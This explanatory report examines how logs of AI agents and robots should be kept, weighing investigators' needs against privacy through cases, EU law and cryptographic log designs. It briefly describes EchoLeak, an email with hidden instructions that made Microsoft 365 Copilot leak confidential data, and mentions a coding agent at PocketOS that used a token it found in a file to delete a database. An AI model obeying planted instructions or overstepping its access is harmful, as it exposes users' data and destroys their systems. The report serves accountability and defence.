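Full logs may contain private details and trade secrets, so the paper separates what every incident report should include from what a company should keep in case investigators ask for it.

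| Kind of data | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | A redacted version, or the parts that are not sensitive | All inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, with times and identifiers |
| System documentation and access | The exact version, public documentation and settings such as the random seed | Training details, a log of changes, and a way to run the same version again |
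| Tools | Each tool's name, version, abilities and access requirements | Every attempted call, the response, any errors, and the tool's state before and after |

Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for logs with EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported to Microsoft in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Outsiders cannot tell from public information whether the model failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or recognised them and obeyed anyway. The first failure would call for better detection and the second for different training, so outsiders also cannot judge whether Microsoft's repair fixed the cause. Records of the model's inputs and written reasoning would help distinguish the two.

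The transcripts had no times for individual actions, and the investigators could not run the main model again, so what OpenAI supplied fell short of this list in two important ways.

Investigations also depend on how long a company keeps its logs. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers opt out of storage altogether. The Hugging Face investigators received most of their transcripts about five weeks after the runs began. Under a 30-day limit, OpenAI could have deleted them by then unless someone had extended the period. Ezell and colleagues recommend such an extension whenever an incident needs further investigation.

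## What a complete record reveals about people

A complete log includes a device's inputs, because investigators cannot explain its actions without them. Those inputs are largely other people's words, faces, homes and files. An investigator needs the sound from a care robot's microphone to learn why it ignored a call for help, and the recording may include a family argument. To learn why an agent sent the wrong attachment, an auditor needs the emails it had read, and many of their senders will never have heard of the agent.

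### Ten entries from a home robot

Here is an invented week in the log of a robot that helps a woman at home.

| | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday 06:40 | Opened front door, user left |
| 2 | Monday 12:15 | Opened front door, user returned |
| 3 | Monday 12:30 | Closed bedroom blinds until 15:00 |
| 4 | Tuesday 10:05 | Took bananas and tomatoes off the shopping list |
| 5 | Wednesday 06:40 | Opened front door, user left |
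| 6 | Wednesday 12:20 | Opened front door, user returned |
| 7 | Wednesday 18:10 | Brought 150 ml of water, total for the day 700 ml |
| 8 | Thursday 09:30 | Carried shopping, user resting left arm |
| 9 | Friday 06:40 | Opened front door, user left |
| 10 | Friday 12:10 | Opened front door, user returned |

No entry mentions a doctor, a hospital or a medicine. A nurse who read all ten would probably still guess that the woman has kidney failure and goes to a clinic for haemodialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood. Patients typically have three sessions a week of about four hours each and are often tired afterwards. Many have to limit how much they drink and avoid foods rich in potassium, such as bananas and tomatoes. They also protect the arm used to connect them to the machine.

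Deleting any single entry would protect the woman very little. Each entry has an innocent explanation, since a part-time job would account for the mornings out and many people dislike tomatoes, but one person is unlikely to have all these habits for unrelated reasons. Even if the operator kept only the six door entries, a burglar could learn from them when she is out.

An investigator might need the same entries. If the robot had miscounted the water and the woman had fallen ill, entry 7 would be among the first to check, and the investigator would have to know about her illness to see why the total mattered.

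### The people in the log

| Person | What the log may contain | Choice about the recording |
|---|---|---|
| User | Requests, routines and signs of illness | Usually accepted the terms of use |
| Household member | Voice, face and habits | May never have seen the terms |
| Bystander | A visitor's conversation or a pedestrian's face | Almost none |
| Employee | Files opened, approvals given and speed of work | Hard to refuse an employer |
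| Third party whose mail an agent reads | Messages and attachments | None, and may not know that an agent is involved |

The user's consent is the easiest to get, but a user who lets an agent read their inbox cannot consent on behalf of everyone who has written to them. Those correspondents face four main harms: someone may reuse the agent's log for a new purpose, a court may order its disclosure, it may leak, and people may censor themselves because they know it exists.

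### Reuse and the Character.AI sale

Character.AI lets people chat with AI characters, some of which pose as therapists or doctors. According to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026), users talk with them for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange on its servers. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its assets, including the chats, up for sale.

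The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Some users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. The company's records link each chat to the user's profile and IP address, which can reveal a rough location, and include risk scores for users the company had flagged.

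Users had reason to expect privacy. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, quotes a chatbot's answer to a question about confidentiality: "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay." The quotation comes from a filing by the US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies. The Trustee called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous". One clause allowed the company to transfer personal information if the business was sold, and the company had updated the policy on 1 July, while looking for a buyer.

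The US Trustee asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that on 30 October the judge only encouraged the company to consider one. By 18 November, Oregon had secured a court-appointed monitor to review the sale, as Nguyen (2026) announced for the state's justice department in *Keeping Kids Safe*.

The first signed contract for Character.AI's sale came from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed on 13 November, which offered $10 million. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the contract required a court order allowing users' chats to be transferred without further consent. Character.AI's privacy assurances would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer made no commitments to replace them. On 23 November, 42 attorneys general objected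 that the buyer could ignore deletion requests and resell the data.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said that the new owner would keep the service running and that the data would move so users could keep their characters and chat histories. The sale excludes the accounts and data of under-18s. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai expects to close it around the end of the month.

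Leaving out minors' accounts meets one of the attorneys general's main demands, although the data would presumably still include children who gave a false age when signing up. Adults who confided in a "therapist" get no such protection. The company is right that many users want their chats to continue, but that only justifies moving the chats of people who ask for it. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that users should at least have to opt in.

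Employees face the same risk. Smalley reports that in October 2026 several members of Congress raised concerns about Google's $10 million offer to the bankrupt airline Spirit for employees' personal data, which Google wanted for training AI models. A company's logs of who approved which agent's actions, and how quickly, could attract similar offers.

### Compelled disclosure and the OpenAI case

A court can order an operator to disclose a log even when the operator and its users object. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023, claiming that the company had trained its models on the newspaper's articles and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced them. Users' chats could provide evidence, but OpenAI was deleting some of them, as users expected.

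On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, according to the ruling quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Must Turn Over ChatGPT Logs in New York Times Case*. OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, so the order made the company keep conversations that people thought they had erased. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June, over OpenAI's objection that it endangered users' privacy. A later order ended this duty for most new chats from 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep those it had already saved.

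The next dispute was about handing over chats. The newspapers originally wanted 120 million but accepted 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the 20 million were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample excluded business and education customers and developers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models.

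OpenAI argued that 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the newspapers' articles, according to Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. By that figure, about 2,000 of the 20 million chats were directly relevant. OpenAI offered to search for those chats and hand over only the matches. Wang rejected the offer and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample in November 2025, and Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026.

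The newspapers had good reason to want the other chats, because judging how often ChatGPT reproduces articles also requires the chats in which it did not. If they received only the matches, they would have to trust that their opponent's search was complete. An auditor has the same problem when the operator chooses which log entries to provide.

Wang relied on two protections for users. OpenAI had to remove identifying details, and only the lawyers could see much of the data. Restricting who can read the data is probably more reliable, because people can often be identified from the content of their chats. Saubestre warned of this in the Character.AI case, particularly for detailed conversations that last for months.

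In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. In July the newspapers asked her court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and hiding its search tools. *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026) reports that they also alleged OpenAI had built a database of about 78 million de-identified chats for its own use before they sued. If so, OpenAI's claim that preparing chats for the court would put users at risk is less convincing. The newspapers also complained that the sample of 20 million was too heavily redacted to use. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by 2 November the parties were waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case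 without a full trial.

The users in the sample were not parties to the lawsuit, and most had probably never asked ChatGPT about a newspaper. The sample left out most agents' logs because it excluded the service through which developers usually connect agents. But the judges based their reasoning on relevance and safeguards, so it could apply to an agent's log in another case.

The same kind of order can cover recordings of bystanders made by robots and vehicles. Waymo's self-driving cars, for example, film everyone they pass, and police in the United States have used search warrants to get the footage.

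### Leaks and self-censorship

In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. An agent's log can be especially valuable to a thief, because a recorder that copies every file the agent opens also copies any access tokens in those files. If PocketOS had kept such a log, anyone who stole it could have used the same token that was used to delete the database.

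Leaks from household robots can be more intimate. MIT Technology Review reported in 2022 that workers hired to label images from test versions of the Roomba robot vacuum had shared some of them, and that the images had ended up on social media. One showed a woman on the toilet. iRobot, the maker, replied that the testers had agreed in writing to the recording. The testers had no such agreement with the workers about posting the images. The images were collected for training rather than for an action log, but a robot that logged its camera's view would store the same scenes.

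Self-censorship is harder to document, because what people decide not to say leaves no entry. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the news of US government surveillance in June 2013. An action log could have a smaller effect, since people may fear a government more than a robot's maker, or a larger one in a home, where people expect not to be overheard. A trial could compare what people ask of a robot when they know it keeps a full log with what they ask when they know it does not.

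Character.AI's users were often very candid, but that is weak evidence that logging does not inhibit people, because some chatbots had promised them confidentiality. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) cites a test in which a "therapist" character told the tester that anything shared would stay between the two of them.

### Data protection principles

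The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to most organisations that handle information about identifiable people. It exempts someone who uses a robot purely at home, but not a company that stores the robot's log. Four of its requirements are hard to reconcile with logging everything.

**Purpose limitation** means that an organisation must have a specific purpose when it collects personal data, and may not later use the data in a way incompatible with that purpose. Investigating accidents involving a particular robot is a specific purpose, but keeping data in case it is needed later is not. This conflicts with the main argument for recording everything, which is that nobody can tell beforehand which steps will matter. An operator that wanted to train a model on its accident logs would have to justify that use separately.

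**Minimisation** means collecting no more than the purpose requires. The operator of a coding agent could reasonably argue that it needs to log every file the agent opens, because the PocketOS agent found its token by opening a file. The operator of a robot that brings water would find it much harder to justify storing a bedroom image every second.

**Storage limitation** means keeping data in identifiable form for no longer than necessary. Keeping data for a few weeks might be enough to investigate a collision, but an auditor looking for bias in a hiring agent might need several years of data, including the CVs and interviews of everyone the agent rejected. Some laws also set a minimum period for keeping certain logs.

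The **right to erasure** lets people have their data deleted in some circumstances. Suppose a dinner guest asks a robot's operator to delete a recording of her voice from a log stored as a hash chain. If the operator removes the entry, the chain no longer verifies, and an auditor may not be able to tell a lawful deletion from a cover-up. Some designs avoid this problem by keeping the content outside the chain. The operator can refuse the request if it needs the recording for a legal claim, but this exception applies much more clearly to an existing dispute than to a possible one.

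The GDPR also gives organisations reasons to keep logs. They must be able to show that they follow its rules, and must keep records of how they process personal data. If a bank let an agent read customers' files without logging it, the bank could not later tell a customer when or why the agent had read theirs.

### Access to log data in *Pankki S*

*Pankki S* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned J.M., who worked for the Finnish bank Pankki S and had an account there. In 2014 he learned that the bank's staff had looked at his customer data several times in late 2013. The bank later dismissed him. On 29 May 2018, four days after the GDPR took effect, he asked the bank who had looked at his data, exactly when, and why.

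The bank explained the purpose but refused to name the employees. J.M. had advised a customer who was owed money by someone who shared J.M.'s surname. The bank had checked whether J.M. was that debtor, which could have been a conflict of interest, and had ruled this out. J.M. complained to Finland's data protection authority, which rejected his request because it regarded the log as the personal data of the employees, not his.

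The court disagreed, holding that the log contained information about both J.M. and the employees, and that he had a right to the date and purpose of each consultation. It reasoned that the dates could help him check whether the bank had acted lawfully, and the number of consultations could help him judge whether its explanation was plausible. He had this right even though the consultations took place before the GDPR applied, because he made his request afterwards.

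J.M. had no general right to the employees' names, because they had acted on the bank's instructions and so did not count as outside "recipients" of his data. A customer can get the names only if they are essential for exercising the customer's own rights, and even then the employees' rights must be taken into account. J.M. mainly doubted the bank's stated reason, and the court noted that someone in his position could complain to the data protection authority, which can demand further information from the bank.

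The ruling was about staff looking at files, but much of it seems to apply to agents too. If a bank's agent read a customer's file 40 times, the customer could probably ask for the dates and purposes. The employees' privacy would matter less, unless the log named the person who gave the agent its task. The court also treated personal data as including information that results from processing, so if a home robot logged a guess that its user was ill, that guess would probably count as her personal data.

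A household log would be harder to share. If a teenager asked for everything a robot had recorded about her, many entries would also contain her parents' voices. Under the ruling, the operator would have to balance their rights against hers, but could not use the conflict to withhold everything.

### Replies to the privacy objection

When a device's job is to respond to someone, a log of its actions can reveal a lot about that person. All ten entries from the home robot describe something the robot did, but together they disclose the woman's illness. Supporters of full logging can answer that recording a device is different from watching a person. That is much less true of a device like this one than of a robot arm in a factory cage, where it is largely true because the log is mostly motor positions and temperatures. It is also true of an agent that tests software on invented data. In *Pankki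 S*, the court held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person, so a log of a machine's actions can also be personal data about its user.

An operator could also seal a robot's log and open it only after an accident or a serious incident, as investigators normally do with an aircraft's flight recorder. That would protect people from curious employees and most everyday misuse, but it offers less protection against a court order or a change of owner. The court required OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, and deleting is a stronger step than sealing. A promise not to open the log is only as reliable as whoever holds the log, and Character.AI's user data is about to have a new holder. Under the GDPR, even storing personal data counts as processing, so the operator needs a legal basis from the start. A log that stays sealed until an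 accident also cannot reveal slow harms such as biased hiring.

The strongest reason to keep a complete record is that people harmed by a device need it too. J.M. could not have checked the bank's explanation without its log. At least seven families have sued Character.AI over suicides or mental health harms that they blame on its chatbots, and the chats are likely to be important evidence. Deleting every chat would protect other users' secrets but could destroy that evidence. Under the GDPR, people who need their data for a legal claim can ask an organisation that no longer needs it to keep it but restrict its use.

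However, a harmed person's interest justifies keeping the relevant part of the log, not everyone's log indefinitely. The families need the chats of the person who was harmed, and perhaps other chats that show whether the company knew of the danger, but they have little need for the conversations of millions of unrelated adults. Nobody knows in advance who will be harmed, though, so an operator has to record people who will never benefit.

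Using the record can also expose the private life of the person it is meant to help. Rose, the woman whose care robot missed her fall, would have had to let investigators examine 24 hours of her life at home. In a lawsuit, the maker's lawyers would probably have seen the record too. She might well have accepted that in exchange for an explanation, but a visitor whose voice was in the same recording would have lost privacy without getting any benefit.

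## Ways to keep a record while limiting what it exposes

An operator can reduce what a log reveals, but most ways of doing so also take something away from the auditor. Three questions help in comparing them:

1. Can an auditor still verify the log?
2. What could someone get with a court order or a stolen key?
3. Which audit questions can nobody answer any more?

### Recording less

Nobody can leak, sell or subpoena data that the recorder never stored.

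| Method | Can an auditor verify the log? | What a court or thief could get | What nobody can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot analyses images itself and logs only the result | Yes, but not the analysis | Results such as "person in kitchen" | Whether the robot misread an image |
| The recorder overwrites data after a fixed time | Yes, for the data that remain | The most recent data | Whether harm built up slowly |
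| The recorder logs only consequential actions | Yes, for those actions | Those actions | Which small steps led to them |

Overwriting protects people only until a court orders the operator to stop, as happened to OpenAI.

Storing the log on the user's own computer also limits who can see it. *Right to History* does this, so the company that made the agent has no copy to sell or lose. A court can still order the user to produce the log. The user could also rewrite it, so an auditor would need a checkpoint held by someone else.

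These methods are well established and require few resources. But an operator that fears awkward evidence can also cite privacy as its reason for recording little. The other techniques keep more of the record and restrict who can read it.

### Hashes in the log, payloads elsewhere

*Agent Flight Recorder* splits each log entry into a short record and a payload, which it stores separately. The short record contains the entry's number, the time, the tool's name, a hash of the payload and a link to the previous record. Because the hash chain covers only the short records, the operator can delete a payload without invalidating the chain.

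Even a strong hash function can't hide a value if there are few enough possibilities to try them all. Suppose an agent phones a customer and logs only a hash of the number. A ten-digit number has ten billion possible values, and someone with the log can hash each one and see which result matches. A single graphics card can compute a billion hashes a second, so this takes ten seconds.

The remedy is a salt, which is a random value that the recorder adds before hashing:

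commitment = H(salt, number)

With a 256-bit salt, an attacker would also have to guess the salt, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Cryptographers call the resulting hash a commitment because the operator can't later find a different number and salt that give the same hash. To prove what the number was, the operator reveals the number and the salt.

Each entry needs its own salt. With a shared salt, two calls to the same customer would have the same hash, and leaking that salt would make every number guessable again. The salt also has to stay secret, so the recorder should store it with the payload and not in the log.

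*Agent Flight Recorder* describes a hash of the unencrypted payload and mentions no salt. That matters little for a long document, but someone could guess a short payload such as "door opened" and check the guess against the hash. The readable tool names and times are a bigger problem for the woman with the home robot, because they would show the door opening early every Monday, Wednesday and Friday even if nobody could read the payloads.

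### A separate key for each entry

Encryption protects the stored payloads from a thief who doesn't have the key. If one key opens all of them, however, the operator can't show an auditor one entry without exposing the rest. *Agent Flight Recorder* therefore gives each entry its own key. It uses HKDF, a standard function that derives new keys from an existing one and that nobody can feasibly run backwards:

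epoch key = HKDF(master key, epoch number)

entry key = HKDF(epoch key, entry identifier)

Suppose an auditor is investigating three entries out of a thousand. The operator hands over the keys for those three entries, and the auditor decrypts their payloads and checks each against the hash in its record. A Merkle proof then links each record to an outside checkpoint. The three keys can't decrypt the other 997 entries, because deriving another entry's key requires the key for its epoch (a batch of entries, usually 100 in the paper's tests).

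Anyone who has an epoch key can read the whole epoch, and anyone who has the master key can read the whole log. By the paper's own account, the scheme works when the operator cooperates with an audit but not when a court compels the operator to hand over an epoch key.

The auditor also has to decide which entries to open without having read them. If 10 of the 1,000 entries break a rule, an auditor who opens three at random will miss all ten about 97% of the time. To have a 97% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would have to open about 300. Readable metadata would narrow the search, but it also exposes the woman's routine.

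The paper's timings leave out encryption. Encrypting half a kilobyte normally takes only microseconds, so managing the keys will probably be the greater burden.

### Erasing an entry by destroying its key

Suppose entry 812 contains the voice of the dinner guest who wants her recording deleted. Deleting only that entry's key doesn't erase the recording, because the operator can derive the key again from the epoch key. *Agent Flight Recorder* therefore requires the operator to destroy or replace the epoch key. By the same logic, that isn't enough while the master key exists, since the operator can derive the epoch key from it again. To erase one recording, the operator would have to save the keys of all the entries it still needs, then destroy both the epoch key and the master key.

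A simpler method is to generate and store a random key for each entry. A key takes 32 bytes, so at one entry a second the keys need about 2.8 MB a day. Deleting a key erases only its entry, and no other key can recover it. The operator must also delete any backups of the key, and can't recall a copy already given to an auditor.

Destroying a key changes none of the short records the chain was built from, so the chain still verifies. An auditor can confirm that entry 812 existed and where it came in the sequence, but can't learn what it contained. An operator could also destroy a key to hide the contents of an embarrassing entry, so the operator should log every erasure as a new entry that gives the reason and identifies the request. An auditor can then ask for the request itself.

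The hash that remains needs a salt too, or someone could still guess a short payload and check it against the hash after the key is destroyed. If the recorder puts the salt inside the encrypted payload, destroying the key also destroys the salt.

### The legal standing of erased keys

On 7 July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, adopted its final guidance on append-only ledgers, *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*. Under the guidelines, encrypted personal data are still personal data. Deleting the key makes the data unreadable if the key has not already leaked, but only until someone breaks the encryption algorithm.

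The board also treats a salted hash as personal data. After the operator deletes the salt, the hash "should not be linkable to the original data", as long as the salt was well chosen and never leaked. Unsalted hashes are generally not enough on a public blockchain. The board is most positive about "perfectly hiding" commitments, which reveal nothing about the data even to someone with unlimited computing power. Once the operator deletes the data and the random value used to make the commitment, nobody can recover or recognise the original.

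The guidelines present encryption and salted hashes as protective measures, but advise against putting personal data on a blockchain in either form because erasing it there is so difficult. During the consultation, Athenas Zephyr Consulting asked whether a hash counts as anonymous once its secret salt is gone. The final text gives only the conditional answer above. In its report on the consultation, the EDPB (2026) says it did not adopt requests to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant.

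A robot's operator controls its own log, so unlike the users of a public blockchain, it can delete the encrypted payload along with the key and leave only a salted hash and some metadata. The guidelines partly exclude chains that a single organisation runs for itself, though the board thinks the same protective measures could be useful there. The remaining metadata could still identify someone, so *Agent Flight Recorder* offers key destruction as a practical mechanism and does not claim that it satisfies the GDPR.

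### Keys split among several parties

An operator that can't open the log alone can't be forced to open it alone. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key so that, for example, any two of three holders can rebuild it. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is 7 and the software picks a random slope of 3:

f(x) = 7 + 3x

f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13, f(3) = 16

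Each holder gets one of the three results. Together, the holders of 10 and 13 can work out that the slope is 3 and the key is 10 − 3 = 7. The holder of 10 can't work out the key alone, because lines with different slopes pass through that point and each gives a different key. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a prime, so a single share reveals nothing about the key.

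Splitting the key doesn't affect the hash chain. A thief needs two shares, and a court has to compel two holders, which takes longer if they are in different countries. But nobody can answer an auditor's questions about the payloads until two holders cooperate, and if two holders lose their shares, nobody can ever read the payloads again.

Splitting does not take the log outside data protection law. Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a person can still be identifiable when different organisations control the data and the means of decrypting them, if they are reasonably likely to combine the two. A legal right to obtain the missing information counts as such a means. The draft was open for comment until 30 October, according to PPC Land (2026).

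### Redaction that leaves the proof valid

An auditor may need to know when an agent sent an email and who approved it, but not what it said. If the recorder hashes the entry as one block, the auditor can check all of it or none of it. Instead, the recorder can hash each field with its own salt and then hash the results together:

entry hash = H( H(s₁, time), H(s₂, approver), H(s₃, text) )

The operator discloses the time, the approver, the salt for each, and the hash of the text. The auditor can then recompute the entry hash without seeing the text, and can see that the operator has withheld exactly one field.

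*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes using two existing techniques for digital credentials, BBS+ and SD-JWT, so that an operator could show that an authorised person had approved an action without revealing who. When several agents pass a task along, each step needs its own proof, and an outsider must not be able to combine the proofs to work out the hidden details. The paper notes that no standard covers this yet.

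The operator can withhold part of a record only if the recorder hashed that part separately. If the recorder hashes a dinner conversation in one-second pieces, the operator can withhold the seconds in which a guest spoke, but can't remove her voice from a second in which the user was also talking. Redaction also fails when the auditor needs the hidden field. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether an email identified a customer has to read the email.

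### Proving that a device kept a rule

Zero-knowledge proofs can keep both a log's data and a model's weights secret. In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, Gopalakrishna (2026) built a system in which a trading agent proves that a client's order is within a limit without revealing the amount. In the paper's example, the order is for $7.35 million and the limit is $10 million.

The agent first commits to the amount v, using a random number r:

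C = vG + rH

G and H are fixed public values in a kind of arithmetic where multiplying is easy but working backwards is infeasible. For any amount there is some r that gives the same C, so C reveals nothing about the amount, a property called perfect hiding. Anyone can calculate limit × G − C, which is a commitment to the limit minus v. The agent proves that v and the limit minus v both lie between 0 and 2³² − 1. If the order were over the limit, the limit minus v would be negative, which in this arithmetic becomes a positive number far outside the range.

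On one virtual processor, proving that a single number lay in that range took 6.2 milliseconds, and checking the 608-byte proof took 1.0 millisecond. The limit requires two such statements, so a full check may take about twice as long, which is still negligible. Each proof is tied to one order, so an agent can't reuse it for another.

The proof leaves the ordinary log intact, and a thief who gets only the proofs learns nothing about the amounts. The pattern of checks can still reveal information, since a burst of checks suggests heavy trading. An auditor can use the proofs to answer only questions that someone turned into a formula beforehand. This works for checking whether an order is below $10 million, but not for judging whether a message is appropriate for the client.

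A valid proof can also cover a false amount, because it uses the amount the agent committed to, which may differ from the one in the client's order. Gopalakrishna proposes tying the proof to attested hardware that reads the amount from the original source, but he has tested this only with a simulated attestation service. If the agent can trade outside the log, the auditor can reach only the verdict Zhao calls "undecidable", even when every logged order passes.

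Proofs about messages are at an earlier stage. *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (Jing and Qi, 2025) reports an overhead below 4.14% for agents that prove facts about their conversations. However, the test sessions had only eight messages, with 64 bytes allowed for each, and the proofs covered only the format and the number of messages of each type. Proving time also grew faster than the number of messages. Proofs about a language model's calculations remain slow. Gopalakrishna cites about 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

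To answer questions that require judgement, *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) puts an AI auditor inside a trusted execution environment, isolated hardware that can also protect a recorder. The auditor reads the private data, answers an outsider's questions and signs the answers, while the raw data never leave the environment. The signature shows which software produced an answer but doesn't show that the answer is right, and an outsider who can't see the data has little chance of catching a mistake.

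### Analysing many conversations together

Some audit questions are about patterns and not about any one person, such as how often a companion chatbot discusses self-harm. Anthropic built a system called Clio, now Anthropic Insights, to study how people use its model Claude in this way. It works in four steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details.
2. The software groups similar summaries and discards small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations.
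3. A larger model writes a short description of each group.
4. Another model checks the descriptions for private information.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested these protections on their own copy of Clio, mixing invented medical chats into real conversations. Their attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the data. The attacker recovered the person's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and the answers it was confident about were almost always right. The fourth step failed to catch major leaks. Fewer chats were vulnerable when the system analysed more chats.

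Anthropic opened the system to some outside researchers in August 2026 and reported that privacy testers had been "unable to reidentify any users". Annamalai and colleagues say those tests did not consider outsiders who plant conversations. They doubt that filters can protect privacy adequately and prefer systems with a formal guarantee. The usual guarantee is differential privacy, which adds enough random noise that the result is almost the same whether or not any one person's data are included.

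Aggregate analysis of conversations is useful for studying harms that develop slowly, such as biased hiring. But nobody can check the published totals without access to the conversations, and a court can demand any conversation that the company keeps. If the company deletes the conversations, nobody can use the totals to work out what happened to any one person.

### A design for the home robot

A maker could combine these techniques for the woman whose ten log entries revealed her kidney failure. The design below is invented, but its parts exist.

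| Data | How the robot protects them | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Images, sound and motor readings | Encrypted, on the robot only | 24 hours, unless someone freezes them |
| Actions and the reasons for them | Encrypted, with a random key and salt for each entry | 30 days |
| Entry numbers, salted hashes and links | Readable | Two years |
| Daily checkpoint | A 32-byte hash, sent to a timestamping authority | Two years |
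| Counts of falls, lost connections and similar faults | Pooled across many homes, with random noise | Indefinitely |

A button, an alarm bracelet or a call from a carer should also be able to freeze the last 24 hours of the log, because a robot can miss an accident, as Rose's did.

The robot writes one encrypted entry every minute, always the same size, even if it only records that nothing happened. At 512 bytes each, the 1,440 daily entries take up about 0.74 MB. Someone who stole the log without the keys couldn't tell when the front door had opened, but an auditor would notice if a minute were missing.

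At midnight the robot encrypts the day's entry keys with a day key. It splits the day key among the woman, the operator and an independent body, then erases its own copy. Any two of the three can rebuild the key. If the robot miscounted her water on Wednesday, she and the operator can rebuild Wednesday's key on her tablet, and she can give the investigator only the entries about water. The investigator can check those entries against Wednesday's checkpoint, but has to trust her selection or ask the independent body to review it.

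If the dinner guest asks the operator to erase her data, the operator has the robot delete the sound recording, any entry that quotes her, and that entry's key. The chain still passes verification, and a new entry records the request. If two holders comply, a court could obtain at most 30 days of actions and one day of images and sound, but it could also order the operator to stop deleting data from then on. Someone who stole the robot might extract that day's keys and the latest recordings.

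The design leaves out zero-knowledge proofs. The robot could use one each day to prove that it had kept her water within a limit without revealing the amount, but the existence of a limit would suggest her illness.

The 30-day limit hinders an auditor more than any of the other choices. If the robot had been bringing her slightly too much water for six months, the pooled counts would not show it, and nobody could tell from the log when this began.

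## Who keeps the record, who may read it, and what that does for trust

The home robot's maker could delete the log entries about the robot's actions after 30 days because nobody had told the company to keep them longer. From December 2027, European law will require logs from many AI systems to be kept for at least six months. The law is much less specific about whether the maker may edit the log during that time, or whether an injured person may see it.

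### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies its logging rules to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that already has to meet one of the safety laws listed in Annex I.

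Article 12 requires the provider, usually the maker, to build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime, and Article 19 requires the provider to keep the resulting logs. Under Article 26(6), the "deployer", the Act's term for an operator that uses the system professionally, must keep them too. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, explains in a non-binding guide that both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise.

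The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* requires the system to be able to record events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications, to monitor the product after sale, and to monitor it in use. The provider has to work out which events those are. Only remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, has a list of minimum contents:

- when each use started and ended;
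- the database the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the people who verified the result.

Recording only the matches protects passers-by whom the system didn't recognise, but an auditor with this minimum log couldn't work out how often the system missed someone it should have found.

Providers and deployers must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and someone who uses a device privately does not count as a deployer. If a home robot stored its log only on the robot, perhaps nobody would have a duty to keep it. That would help the household's privacy, but an investigator would have to rely on what the household had saved.

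The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. The recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, attribute the delay partly to late technical standards, which had made compliance harder than expected. The table applies the new dates to some examples.

| System | Position under the AI Act | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that screens job applicants | High-risk under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
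| AI that controls an insulin pump | Normally high-risk under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Robot that counts as machinery | Similar duties to come through the machinery regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Coding agent like the one at PocketOS | Usually not high-risk | None |

Robots fall under separate rules because the 2026 regulation moved machinery out of the Act's full high-risk regime. A legal guide, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, explains that the European Commission must write the high-risk requirements into the machinery regulation, along with some other provisions, including Article 19, which requires makers to keep logs. The guide's list does not include Article 26, which requires organisations that use a system to keep its logs. Unless the Commission adds a similar duty, a robot's maker would have to keep logs but a care home using the robot might not.

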